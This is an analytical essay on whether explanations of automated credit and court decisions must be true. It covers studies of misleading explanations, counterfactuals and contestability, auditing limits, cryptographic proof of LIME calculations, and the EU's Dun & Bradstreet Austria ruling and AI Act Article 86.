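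| Reasoning | Reported an error | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Important step left out | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invents a detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Since 15.5% reported an error where there was none, some of the 39.4% were probably guessing too. The researchers had also asked these people to look for an error, which gave them an advantage over most applicants, including Ana, who aren't asked whether something is missing from their letters.

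The high scores for invented details are less reassuring for cases like Elif's. Participants could check the reasoning against the picture and the story, but Elif cannot check her letter against the formula. Her credit history may really be short, and the letter doesn't contradict itself, so she lacks both clues that helped the participants.

Words such as "clearly" and "definitely" also lowered the odds of people reporting an error, by about 39% compared with a neutral tone, but did not change how much people said they trusted the system. A lender that wants applicants to catch its mistakes should therefore avoid sounding more certain than it is.

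An explanation can mislead without containing anything false. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, asked 50 people to choose between routes on a map marked with travel times. Software agents then recommended routes that were usually slower, and gave reasons close to meaningless. One agent wrote truthfully and at length about road layouts and traffic signals. Another compared its route only with worse ones. Each of these two changed people's choices more than 43% of the time, and 88% of participants changed their minds at least once. When asked which agent they would install in their own cars, participants most often chose the long-winded one.

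True and relevant explanations can fail too if readers don't see their significance. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had help from a model that was sometimes deliberately biased. One biased version rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians saw heatmaps with the model's predictions and 231 did not.

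The clinicians were right about 73% of the time without help. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding heatmaps did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy, even though the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. A heatmap shows which parts of an image a model relied on, but not how it interpreted them. A doctor who sees a highlighted bone may not realise that the model is in effect estimating the patient's age. A sentence such as "this model rates everyone over 80 as likely to have pneumonia" would make the bias harder to miss.

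### Fewer appeals and more trust

In November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin reported that explanations make people more willing to accept unfavourable decisions. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, they asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the third got no explanation.

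On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

A lower intention to appeal is good only if the ruling was right. The three groups got different explanations, but the study did not vary whether the explanation was true or whether the ruling was just. A general description of the AI reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the recommendation did, even though such a description can be the same for everyone and so gives no one a reason to think the ruling in their own case was correct.

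The effect could be large at the lender that refuses 9,000 people, 2,000 of whom would have repaid. Suppose half of the people it refuses complain, and a soothing new letter cuts this to 40%, both among those who would have repaid and among those who wouldn't. Complaints fall from 4,500 to 3,600. The lender can report that its customers are happier, even though 200 of the 900 people who no longer complain had a good case.

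If false explanations reassure people as well as true ones, then neither a recipient's satisfaction nor a fall in complaints is evidence that the lender has answered for its decision. A regulator should check whether people with good grounds to complain do so more often than people without them, and whether the new letters have widened that gap. To find out, someone has to review a sample of refusals, including ones that nobody complained about.

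Low trust is not evidence of accountability either. A correct letter about her postcode could reasonably lead Ana to trust the lender less, and the letter would then have served its purpose.

### When a short letter becomes a false one

Correctness can conflict with comprehensibility, because a full account is often hard to follow. Lakkaraju and Bastani cite research in which longer explanations made it harder for people to work out what a model would do. A lender therefore has to leave some details out of an explanation, and some simplifications are defensible even though they are not strictly true. It is hard to tell whether a shorter statement has only lost detail or has become false.

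A practical way to decide is to ask what a typical reader will conclude from the statement, and check those conclusions against the formula. Here are four versions of Ana's letter:

| Letter | What Ana will probably conclude | Is it true of the formula? |
|---|---|---|
| "You missed a payment." | With a clean record she would get the loan, and nothing else counted against her | The first part is true and the second is false |
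| "You missed a payment, among other reasons." | Something else counted, and she should ask what | Yes |
| "You missed a payment and live in a flagged postcode." | Both counted, and perhaps both must change | Both counted, but changing one is enough |
| "You missed a payment and live in a flagged postcode. Without one of these you would have got the loan." | Both counted, and changing one is enough | Yes |

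The last version leaves out the weights, the threshold and her income, but she is unlikely to conclude anything false from it. The original letter is literally true, but it is false if taken as a full answer to "why did you refuse me?"

The third version shows how much can depend on a few words. Ana might spend years repairing her record and also move house, when either would have been enough. In Arunkumar's public housing example, either fact alone ruled the family out, so "without one of these" would be false.

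The lender can therefore give Ana an explanation that is both correct and clear by adding one sentence. That may be impossible for a model with hundreds of interacting features, where any short list will suggest something untrue about the others. The lender can still say that the list is partial, as the second version does, but then the applicant has to ask for the rest and the lender has to be able to provide it.

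### Explanations in layers

A layered explanation starts with a short statement and lets the reader ask for more. Ana would first get the fourth letter and, on request, the formula with her own figures and a note on what each one means. A regulator, or an expert acting for Ana, could also see the evidence for the postcode rule and the results for all applicants. Layering suits the different needs of applicants, judges and auditors, and it spares Ana the kind of long-winded explanation that misled drivers in Masters and colleagues' experiment.

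There is little evidence that layers protect people from misleading explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six law students ask for different explanations of their bail model, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model, compared with 88% of those who saw just the most misleading explanation. But the sample was very small, and the researchers had recruited the students to scrutinise a model, whereas applicants have less training and less time.

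Masters and colleagues recommend making the full data behind a decision available on demand. They tested several such recommendations together, using an agent that still promoted its own route but listed all the routes in a plain table, ranked by speed. It changed people's choices only 10.7% of the time. The agent also gave no reasons and avoided chatty language, so the result does not show how much the data contributed.

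Layered explanations also work only if readers notice that they need the next layer. Most people in Park and colleagues' experiment did not notice that a step was missing, even when asked. If Ana's first letter names only the missed payment, she is unlikely to request the formula, and the lender could later say in its defence that the information about her postcode was available all along. The top layer therefore has to be true by itself and mention anything that could change her view of the decision, leaving only further detail to the lower layers.

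Some designs make people think before they see the machine's conclusion. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment in which limiting people's access to AI recommendations forced them to reason for themselves and reduced their over-reliance on the system, though they found this more demanding. This could work for a caseworker, who might have to record her own view of an application before seeing the score, but not for Ana, because the letter she opens already contains the refusal.

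### The value of being given reasons

Defenders of procedural justice, the idea that fair treatment matters apart from the result, could object that all this treats explanations only as a means to an end. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons to let people contest a court's decision. Contesting helps to correct errors, and being allowed to contest respects people's dignity, either as rational agents or as members of a community who care how others treat them. On this view, giving Ana reasons shows that she matters, even if she never uses them.

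The Dublin experiment gives this reply some support. According to ResponseSource, feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. People who lose a case care whether the court took them seriously, and it would be wrong to dismiss this as a mistake. A court that gets fewer appeals because it gives honest reasons has done good.

But the reply does not cover false reasons. If respect means treating Elif as someone who can weigh reasons and act on them, the lender does not respect her when it gives her a reason it did not use. If respect is more about the relationship between them, an invented reason is still a poor way to show it, just as a false excuse is between friends. A lender that made an honest mistake has shown Elif some respect, although she still has the wrong information.

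A lender that cannot find the reason for its decision would also show respect by admitting this, but applicants surveyed would probably rate such a letter lower than a confident false one. Elif will feel respected as long as she believes what the lender told her, so asking her how she feels cannot reveal whether its explanation was true.

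## Contesting a decision and checking its explanation

Contestability is a person's ability to challenge a decision about them and have it corrected if it is wrong. A correct explanation can help with this, but how much it helps depends on what else the person can find out. Suppose a lender refuses Ana a loan and tells her only true things about its formula. She may still have nothing to use against the refusal, because the lender chooses which truths to tell her and she cannot confirm them.

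### Three true answers for Ana

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Ana scored 5 and needed 10, so the lender has at least three such explanations to choose from.

| "You would have got the loan if..." | Her score | What Ana might do next |
|---|---|---|
| "you had not missed a payment" | 11 | Pay on time and apply again |
| "you lived in an unflagged postcode" | 10 | Ask why her address should count |
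| "you earned 52,500 euros" | 10 | Look for a better-paid job |

Only the second answer reveals a factor she might challenge as unfair, and she will hear it only if the lender picks it. Developers often program software to pick the smallest change, but someone still has to decide whether a missed payment is a smaller change than a new address or an extra 12,500 euros a year.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) examine how far counterfactual explanations help people contest decisions. They separate contesting a past decision from recourse, which means changing your circumstances to get a better decision next time. Advice about recourse has to name something the person can change, but people often cannot change at will the factors a decision-maker should not use, such as race or age. A lender that gives each applicant one piece of practical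 advice will therefore rarely give them grounds for complaint.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh use "explanation hacking" to mean picking whichever true explanation suits the decision-maker. They would require the explanation that best helps the person understand why they got that decision. Huang and Grote reply that this requires too little. If a rejected job applicant would have got the job had he been white, he has a complaint even if race was not the main reason. Ana's case supports this objection. Her missed payment lowered her score more than her postcode did, so a rule that required only the main reason would allow the letter she already has.

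Requiring every relevant counterfactual would mean checking many combinations of factors. In one example, a model rejected an applicant and would still have rejected her if she had been white or if she had been a man, but it would have accepted a white man with the same record. Checking race and gender separately would miss this combined effect. With ten suspect factors, each with one alternative value, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

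Even a correct counterfactual may not be enough to overturn a decision. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn the decision, and they ask only for the first. Kyle Behm, a job applicant who scored "red" on a personality test, would need to know that a better result would have got him an interview. He would also have to show that his bipolar disorder caused the low score and that it did not affect his work. He had job reports to support the latter.

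Sometimes a counterfactual explanation helps only an expert. Huang and Grote imagine a model that rates Yaojun as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that it would not have done so if he were not vegan. Linking vegan diets to fatigue is reasonable in general because they tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the link probably doesn't apply to him. He can object only because he knows enough medicine to see this.

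Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find clerical errors. In another example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She would notice the mistake if the bank told her she would have qualified with a debt-to-income ratio she already has, but the bank might name a different change instead. Huang and Grote propose showing applicants the data and asking whether it is right. Ana's lender could do this by printing three facts in her letter.

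Evidence is mixed on whether explanations lead people to object at all. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which explanations alone did not prompt people to question the decision process, and another in which counterfactuals did, by exposing inconsistencies in the system.

### An error somewhere nearby

If Ana thinks the lender misjudged her, she needs evidence that it was wrong about her in particular. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanation methods cannot provide this evidence, even when the explanations are accurate.

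Freiesleben and colleagues judge decisions by the decision-maker's own standards. Suppose a lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and accepts applicants whose risk of default is at most 10%. It refused Dev, who would have repaid, so the refusal was a mistake given that aim. But if 15% of people with his income, payment record and postcode default, the refusal was still the right conclusion from the facts the lender had. They call a decision "normatively" contestable if it is wrong about the person, and "epistemically" contestable if the person's features don't warrant it. They also define two weaker levels, which concern errors about similar people.

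| Level | What has gone wrong | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the person | Further facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not what the person's true features warrant | Wrong facts in the file, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The decision would be wrong for some similar person | A counterfactual, or a rule found by the method Anchors, that conflicts with a sound intuition |
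| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimated risk is wrong for some similar person | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

A counterfactual shows why the lower levels are weak. Suppose Ana's lender refuses a man with a clean record who lives in a flagged postcode and earns 37,400 euros. He scores 9.96, and the lender truthfully tells him that another 100 euros of income would have been enough. He objects that he and an otherwise identical applicant earning 100 euros more are so alike that they should get the same decision. If he is right, one of the two decisions is a mistake, but it could be the other applicant's approval, so he has no claim to the loan even though the explanation is faithful.

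LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. Suppose it indicates that a higher income lowers an applicant's chance of approval, when income should only help. If LIME's simple model fits closely enough, the lender's risk estimates must be wrong for some cases similar to hers, but perhaps by too little to change anybody's decision. Anchors, which looks for a set of facts that almost always determines the output in similar cases, has the same limit as counterfactuals. All three arguments also depend on the applicant's intuition being right, and it may not be. For example, a lender can properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, even if they are otherwise alike.

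This argument is convincing about mistaken predictions, but it does not cover decisions made on forbidden grounds, and Freiesleben and colleagues set ethical objections aside. "You would have got the loan at an unflagged address" describes the decision about Ana herself rather than a similar applicant. If the law or the lender's policy prohibited using postcodes, that true statement would be enough to show that the lender had broken the rule in her case.

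### Evidence that could reverse the refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is proof that the decision-maker had its facts wrong. If a credit bureau confused Ana with somebody else and she never missed a payment, her true score is 11. Once she proves this, the lender cannot keep refusing her without casting doubt on its own formula. Applicants should therefore be able to see the facts the lender holds about them and run the model with different ones, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access.

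A correct explanation is more useful here than they suggest. Ana has little reason to look for proof that she paid on time until she learns that a missed payment counted against her.

The second kind is "overruling evidence", meaning facts that the model never considered. If software flags a student's work for cheating, she can produce her early drafts. Ana can show that she missed her payment because her bank's website was down. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a decision-maker makes the best possible predictions from its information, more information cannot raise its expected number of mistakes. Such a decision-maker therefore has its own reason to consider this evidence. In practice, the lender has no formula for website failures, so Ana has to persuade someone with the authority to act that the failure changes her risk.

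The third kind is predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models disagree about a person. Suppose the lender trains 100 models in the same way, and 70 refuse Ana while 30 approve her. A model picked at random then has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, because 30 of the models are wrong if her features warrant a refusal and 70 are wrong if they warrant approval.

That is a good reason for a person to look at Ana's application again, but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal. The guaranteed chance of error is the share of models in the smaller group, which can't exceed 50%, so the calculation alone can't show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. Ana also can't do the calculation herself, because only the lender can train the other models.

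### Why one applicant cannot detect a lie

Ana could rely on what the lender told her, but Dev cannot, because Birch blamed his new job when he had lost points for his postcode. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a service that misleads people this way to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and tells them it was their shoes.

Dev can check that he has been in his job for only eight months and that Birch refused him. Both facts fit the stated reason, but a bank that really did refuse people with new jobs would have sent him the same letter. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that for any single decision, some innocent rule would have produced the same result, so one person with one explanation cannot tell whether the service is lying. The proof doesn't require a complicated model, so it applies even to a formula with three parts.

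Birch approved Gwen, who matches Dev in everything but her postcode, so a new job cannot have been enough for a refusal. Le Merrer and Trédan show that a service that hides its use of a factor must treat at least one pair like Gwen and Dev inconsistently. Finding such a pair proves that something is wrong, but failing to find one proves little, because the tester may not have looked in the right place.

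Such pairs can be rare. Le Merrer and Trédan trained neural networks on data about 1,000 German bank customers. They then replaced four sensitive facts about a customer (employment, sex and marital status, age, and whether the person was a foreigner) with another customer's. The result changed only about 4% of the time, and less often when they replaced only one fact. They estimate that a tester would need from over a hundred to a few thousand pairs, depending on the fact, to be 99% confident of catching a hidden factor. A service can also block people who send it many queries.

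### Comparing many letters

Dev might join other applicants or ask a campaign group to collect their letters. Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation, who distinguished this kind of collective challenge from an individual one. It helps when somebody like Gwen turns up, but *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows why a collection of letters may not be enough.

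Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study explanations that describe how a model behaves for people similar to the applicant, as LIME's do. An auditor who sees only decisions and explanations can test such an explanation by checking whether it predicts the decisions about other people it covers. If it covers one applicant in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 applicants will include about ten people to check it against, but if it covers one in a billion, the auditor will probably never find anyone. They prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people each explanation covers.

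That share can be tiny. In an example they constructed, a simple linear explanation has to fail in one of two ways. Either it gives the wrong result for at least a sixth of the people it covers, or it covers a share of the population no larger than

3^(1 − d)

where d is the number of features. With 20 features, this is less than one person in a billion.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors can give auditable explanations in the simpler case of tables with few features. For example, the rule that nobody with Ana's two marks gets a loan on an income of up to 50,000 euros covers many applicants. Their results do not apply to SHAP, because SHAP does not define which other people its shares describe. They also warn that an explanation can predict nearby decisions well and still mislead in other ways.

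The auditor in Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's analysis cannot choose which cases it sees. An auditor who could choose which applications to run would need far fewer cases, at least to check a specific claim. They conclude that a collective without access to the model can never guarantee that the model's explanations are trustworthy, and that an independent auditor needs more access.

### The lender's interest in the answer

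An auditor would need less access if the lender had every reason to explain its decisions truthfully. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones. A developer looking for faults in her own model wants the truth about it, as does a company that builds software for diagnosing skin cancer and works closely with the doctors who use it. A lender, however, knows that an applicant may use its explanation to challenge a decision, so it has an incentive to make its decisions look incontestable.

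Post-hoc explanations make this easy because the lender can choose among many methods and settings, such as the SHAP reference, without reporting any false numbers. Bordt and colleagues conclude that these explanations are unsuitable for holding an unwilling party to account, and that testing an explanation can at best show that it is consistent with the decision. They think examiners would usually do better to test the decisions directly and ignore the explanations.

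This is good advice for a regulator looking for discrimination, who can compare how the lender treats people like Dev and Gwen without reading their letters. But Ana does not know what to test until somebody tells her what counted in the decision. A stated reason also commits the lender to a claim that others can refute, as Gwen's loan refuted Birch's claim. The better conclusion is that people other than the lender should also be able to check its explanations.

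The conflict of interest is also only partial, because a lender loses business when it refuses people who would have repaid. The lender therefore has some reason to welcome the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues describe, and they acknowledge that their account works best when both sides want accurate decisions. It has much less reason to reveal a postcode rule that predicts repayment well but looks bad. Bordt and colleagues argue that a society unwilling to leave the user of an opaque model any discretion must forbid such models and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

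### Opening the model and keeping records

The most direct check is to let an independent auditor examine the model. An auditor with the lender's formula could recalculate Ana's score, see that her postcode lowered it by five points, and find every letter that left out a postcode. If the model were opaque, the auditor could run as many altered applications through it as necessary. The lender would not have to publish anything, which answers most of its concerns about trade secrets.

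But the auditor has to know that this is the model that refused Ana, because the lender may have changed its formula since or shown the auditor a different one. A decision log can help by recording the input facts, the score, the threshold, the model version and the reasons the lender sent. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes that organisations keep such records for three years and run any tests on the version that made the decision. If the organisation has not kept that version, Stewart would presume in the applicant's favour, much as courts may do when a party loses relevant evidence. Without such a presumption, a lender with something to hide would have a reason to keep poor records.

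The lender writes the log, so an auditor cannot tell from the log alone whether the lender kept it honestly. The auditor needs to compare a sample of entries with outside evidence, such as applicants' copies of their letters and the credit bureau's files.

### Letting applicants test the model

Ana could find out more if the lender let her change the facts in her application and see the result. Huang and Grote recommend allowing several such queries, chosen by the applicant. Stewart proposes giving anyone who receives an adverse decision 30 days to request access to a test interface, where they could make up to 50 queries. In an invented example, an AI system gives Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, although it does not prove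 unlawful discrimination.

The main advantage is that the lender no longer picks the counterfactual. Ana could enter an unflagged postcode and discover the postcode rule in one query, even if her letter mentioned only the missed payment.

She would first have to think of trying it. Huang and Grote compare her position to that of a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows everything about her own life but not which part matters. Like Vredenburgh, they suggest giving people case workers who know the law, the subject and the model. Stewart proposes that the interface automatically run a standard set of tests, including ones for race, gender, age and disability, and send the applicant a plain-language report. Automatic testing seems the better default because it also helps people who suspect nothing. Case workers could then concentrate on unusual cases like Yaojun's.

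Lenders have reasons to limit the number of queries, since Huang and Grote note that people can use repeated queries to reconstruct a model or infer private information from it. Stewart argues that 50 queries are far too few to map a complicated model. But 50 are more than enough for a simple model like the one Ana's lender uses. If the interface showed Ana her score, three queries, one for each feature, would give her every weight in the lender's formula. To keep the weights secret, the lender could show her only whether she would get the loan, which is all she needs to find the postcode rule.

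A dishonest lender could also make the interface behave differently from the system that makes real decisions, as some carmakers made cars behave differently during emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced tests by regulators, logs that show whether the two systems process applications differently, and penalties. The interface therefore supplements an outside auditor but cannot replace one.

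Stewart expects the cost to be modest because most people would not use the interface. About 200 million Americans use credit, and they file about 8 million disputes a year under the law on credit reports. These figures are a rough guide at best, because applicants might test a refusal more often than they dispute a credit report, particularly if the test were automatic.

### Proving a calculation without revealing the model

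Cryptography can offer some assurance without showing anyone the model. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, combine two techniques. A commitment fixes the model's numbers without disclosing them, rather like a sealed envelope that the lender deposits in advance. A zero-knowledge proof then convinces the applicant that a statement about the contents is true, while revealing nothing else about them. The system works as follows:

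1. The lender publishes a commitment to its model and to the settings of its explanation method.
2. For each application, it sends the decision, a LIME explanation, and a proof that it calculated the explanation correctly from the committed model.
3. The applicant's software checks the proof against the commitment.

LIME uses random numbers, so a lender might keep trying new numbers until it got an explanation it liked. To prevent this, the lender and the applicant each contribute to the random numbers, so that neither can control the result.

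In tests with neural networks on three standard datasets, producing a proof took at most 90 seconds, and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds. At that rate, a lender using one server could produce proofs for 9,000 refusals in under ten days.

This would stop Birch from inventing reasons. LIME would give the length of Dev's job little or no weight because the formula doesn't use it, so Birch could not produce a valid proof for a letter that said otherwise. A lender also could not make its decisions with one model and explain them with a more acceptable one.

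But the proof shows only that the lender ran LIME correctly, not that LIME's explanation is faithful to the model. LIME's weights for Ana's two marks depended on which altered copies counted as near, and the lender could prove the result for whichever definition it chose. It could also produce a valid proof for a calculation that used somebody else's payment record. Yadav and colleagues solve the problem of dishonest calculation, but somebody still has to examine the choice of method, the data and the defence of the postcode rule.

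### Access to evidence in 168 cases

Stewart also offers evidence that access matters, from 168 challenges to algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. The challenges, most of them American, concerned jobs, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, public benefits, credit and insurance, and online platforms. Stewart counted a challenge as successful if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a favourable judgment, a court order or a formal finding by a regulator. Challengers had "full" access if they got the inputs and outputs plus either the system's logic or comparable cases, and "partial" access if they got only the outputs or could infer patterns from overall data. The table leaves out 48 cases still in progress.

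| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The six claims that failed despite full access were all against online platforms. Stewart attributes the failures to an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and evidence is of little use if the law does not recognise the complaint.

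The quality of the explanation made no visible difference. Among challengers with access to evidence, 94% succeeded with a detailed explanation from the organisation, 92% with a vague one and 94% with none. Four challengers had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and all four lost.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission won a $365,000 settlement from the tutoring company iTutorGroup after data on many applicants showed that its software was screening out older people. By contrast, in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a judge's use of the COMPAS software in sentencing, even though the defendant could not find out how the software had weighted the facts about him.

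Stewart does not claim that access causes success, and lists five ways case selection could have produced the pattern. Lawyers may turn down clients whose claims they cannot prove, and people may drop a claim when the evidence shows no wrongdoing. Companies may settle to avoid embarrassing disclosures. Experienced lawyers choose promising cases, and judges may order disclosure in cases they already favour. More simply, people with strong cases may be more likely both to obtain the evidence and to win.

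The coding adds to these doubts. Stewart classified every case alone, then reclassified 50 of them two weeks later. The two rounds agreed 94% of the time on access, 96% on outcomes and 88% on explanations, but this shows only that Stewart was fairly consistent. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims remained general. Challengers with specific claims are more likely to win anyway, so this rule itself creates part of the link between access and winning.

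The counts also conflict, with 10 failures without access in one table and 12 in another. In the text, Stewart describes claims against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as failures despite access, but the list of cases records all three as having no access. Some entries were not lawsuits, including one about a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned after an internal audit. Three of the failures without access, all involving Uber or Lyft, ended because of arbitration, which could have kept the claims out of court however good the evidence was. This group is so small that a few doubtful cases matter a great deal.

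It is still very plausible that people rarely win without evidence. The finding about explanations is much less informative, because Stewart graded how detailed they were, not whether they were true. If the lender had told Elif that it deducted exactly five points for her short credit history, her letter would have counted as a high-quality explanation, whether or not that was true.

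## What laws and technical standards require of explanations

A law can require that a lender give an explanation, that the applicant can understand it, that it is consistent, or that it is true. Legislators have mostly written about clarity, and courts have had to decide whether a clear but false letter like Elif's would satisfy their rules. The most important European case arose from a phone contract for ten euros a month.

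### The ten-euro contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone operator had refused to sign or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract with her because an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK sought an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people who face certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to provide this information. The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to disclose any more than it already had because of a trade secret.

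It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, a federal court found this insufficient. For example, if Ana's lender told her that it gave equal weight to her income, payment record and address, she still wouldn't know which had counted against her.

CK had won, but she got nothing more. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done its duty, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling. She went back to court, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's minimum was:

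- the personal data the company had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. A similar list from Birch, with the facts about each applicant, could have shown Dev that Gwen, who was just as new in her job, got her loan.

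The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company had given CK untrue information. The company had disclosed a score that indicated very good credit standing, yet the profiling behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether people have a right to enough information to verify an explanation. It thought the right of access would otherwise be useless, because any company could supply false information.

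### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice of the EU held that people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a particular result. It reasoned that the purpose of the explanation is to help people use their GDPR rights to give their view of an automated decision and to contest it, and that these rights don't fully protect people who cannot understand the reasons for the decision. This reasoning is close to the argument that answerability requires correct explanations.

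The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, a kind of counterfactual explanation.

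Elif's letter fails this standard because her lender never applied a rule about credit history. Ana's lender did apply the rule in her letter, but "you missed a payment" did not tell her that the lender had also used her income and address. The best of the four versions of her letter names both marks and says she would have got the loan without one of them. That version would probably pass if it also said that the lender had looked at her income.

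The judges then considered the mismatch in CK's case. If it arose because the company had never shown her the profile it made for the phone operator, she was entitled to see that profile. The company also had to explain why the profile's result differed from the one it had sent her, which meant explaining how it had really produced the profile. The GDPR therefore requires a company to explain the calculation that affected the person.

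The Court ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal its trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its law that, as a rule, denied people access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

### Whether EU law gives a right to an accurate explanation

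Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, is much more critical of the judgment and argues that the GDPR and the Court provide a right to an explanation, "not a right to an accurate explanation". Companies produce and select the explanations themselves, and they would rather not be held to account. For some opaque models, they may have only approximations that contradict one another. Metikoš also reads the Court as excluding the technical information that outsiders would need for an independent check. An explanation may then calm people without helping them contest decisions.

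Taken literally, this objection conflicts with the judgment. The Court used the words "actually applied" in both its reasoning and its formal ruling, and a false explanation does not describe what the company actually applied. If any explanation were enough, the Court would have had no reason to make Dun & Bradstreet explain the profile that led to CK being refused instead of the good score the company had sent her.

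The Court also did not go so far as to exclude technical information. It held that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation by itself, and it quoted guidelines under which a company does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm. Neither point prevents a lender from attaching its formula to a plain explanation.

But Metikoš is right about checking. The Court of Justice of the EU gave CK a right to a true explanation but no way to find out whether she had received one. The Vienna court had asked whether people must get enough information to determine that the decision was really based on what the company told them. The Court of Justice replied only that another part of Article 15 lets people check their personal data. But an explanation can be false even when the data are correct, as Birch's was for Dev. The Court also did not adopt the expert's list of other scores.

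The data protection authority could find out for her, because the GDPR lets it obtain all the information it needs from a company. Metikoš replies that these authorities are already overworked and that companies can use the trade-secret procedure to delay. CK's own case supports the point about delay, since the Court of Justice ruled more than five years after she had won in Austria, and the dispute then had to go back to Vienna.

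The Court also did not specify how close an approximation has to be. If a lender bases its letters on LIME, and LIME's simple model matches the lender's opaque one in 90% of similar cases, it is unclear whether the lender has described the principles it actually applied. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, which Metikoš co-wrote, treats whether explanations must be faithful or can be plausible approximations as an open question. The Court's wording favours faithfulness, but it set no test, and different tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

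A lender could avoid part of this problem by giving counterfactuals, since it can confirm each one by running the model again. But it might choose the counterfactual that suits it best. The Court referred to changes in "the personal data taken into account", which suggests that a lender should cover all the data it used, not just one item it selects, though a national court might accept less.

Metikoš would like the law to require interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and regrets that the Court does not address this. The judgment does not require them, but a company that uses any other kind of model bears the risk. If a lender lets a language model decide and cannot find out why it refused Ana, the lender cannot use the model's complexity as a defence.

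### The AI Act and its starting date

The GDPR right to an explanation covers decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice extended the rules to certain scores that feed into someone else's decision. But if a clerk at Ana's lender really weighs her application and treats the score as one consideration, the GDPR may not entitle her to an explanation.

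The AI Act's *Article 86* fills much of this gap. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, except for critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives credit scoring that denies people loans as an example of a high-risk use.

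The person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is broader than an explanation of a score. If the clerk's irritable phone call with Ana led to the refusal, that call was a main element of the decision.

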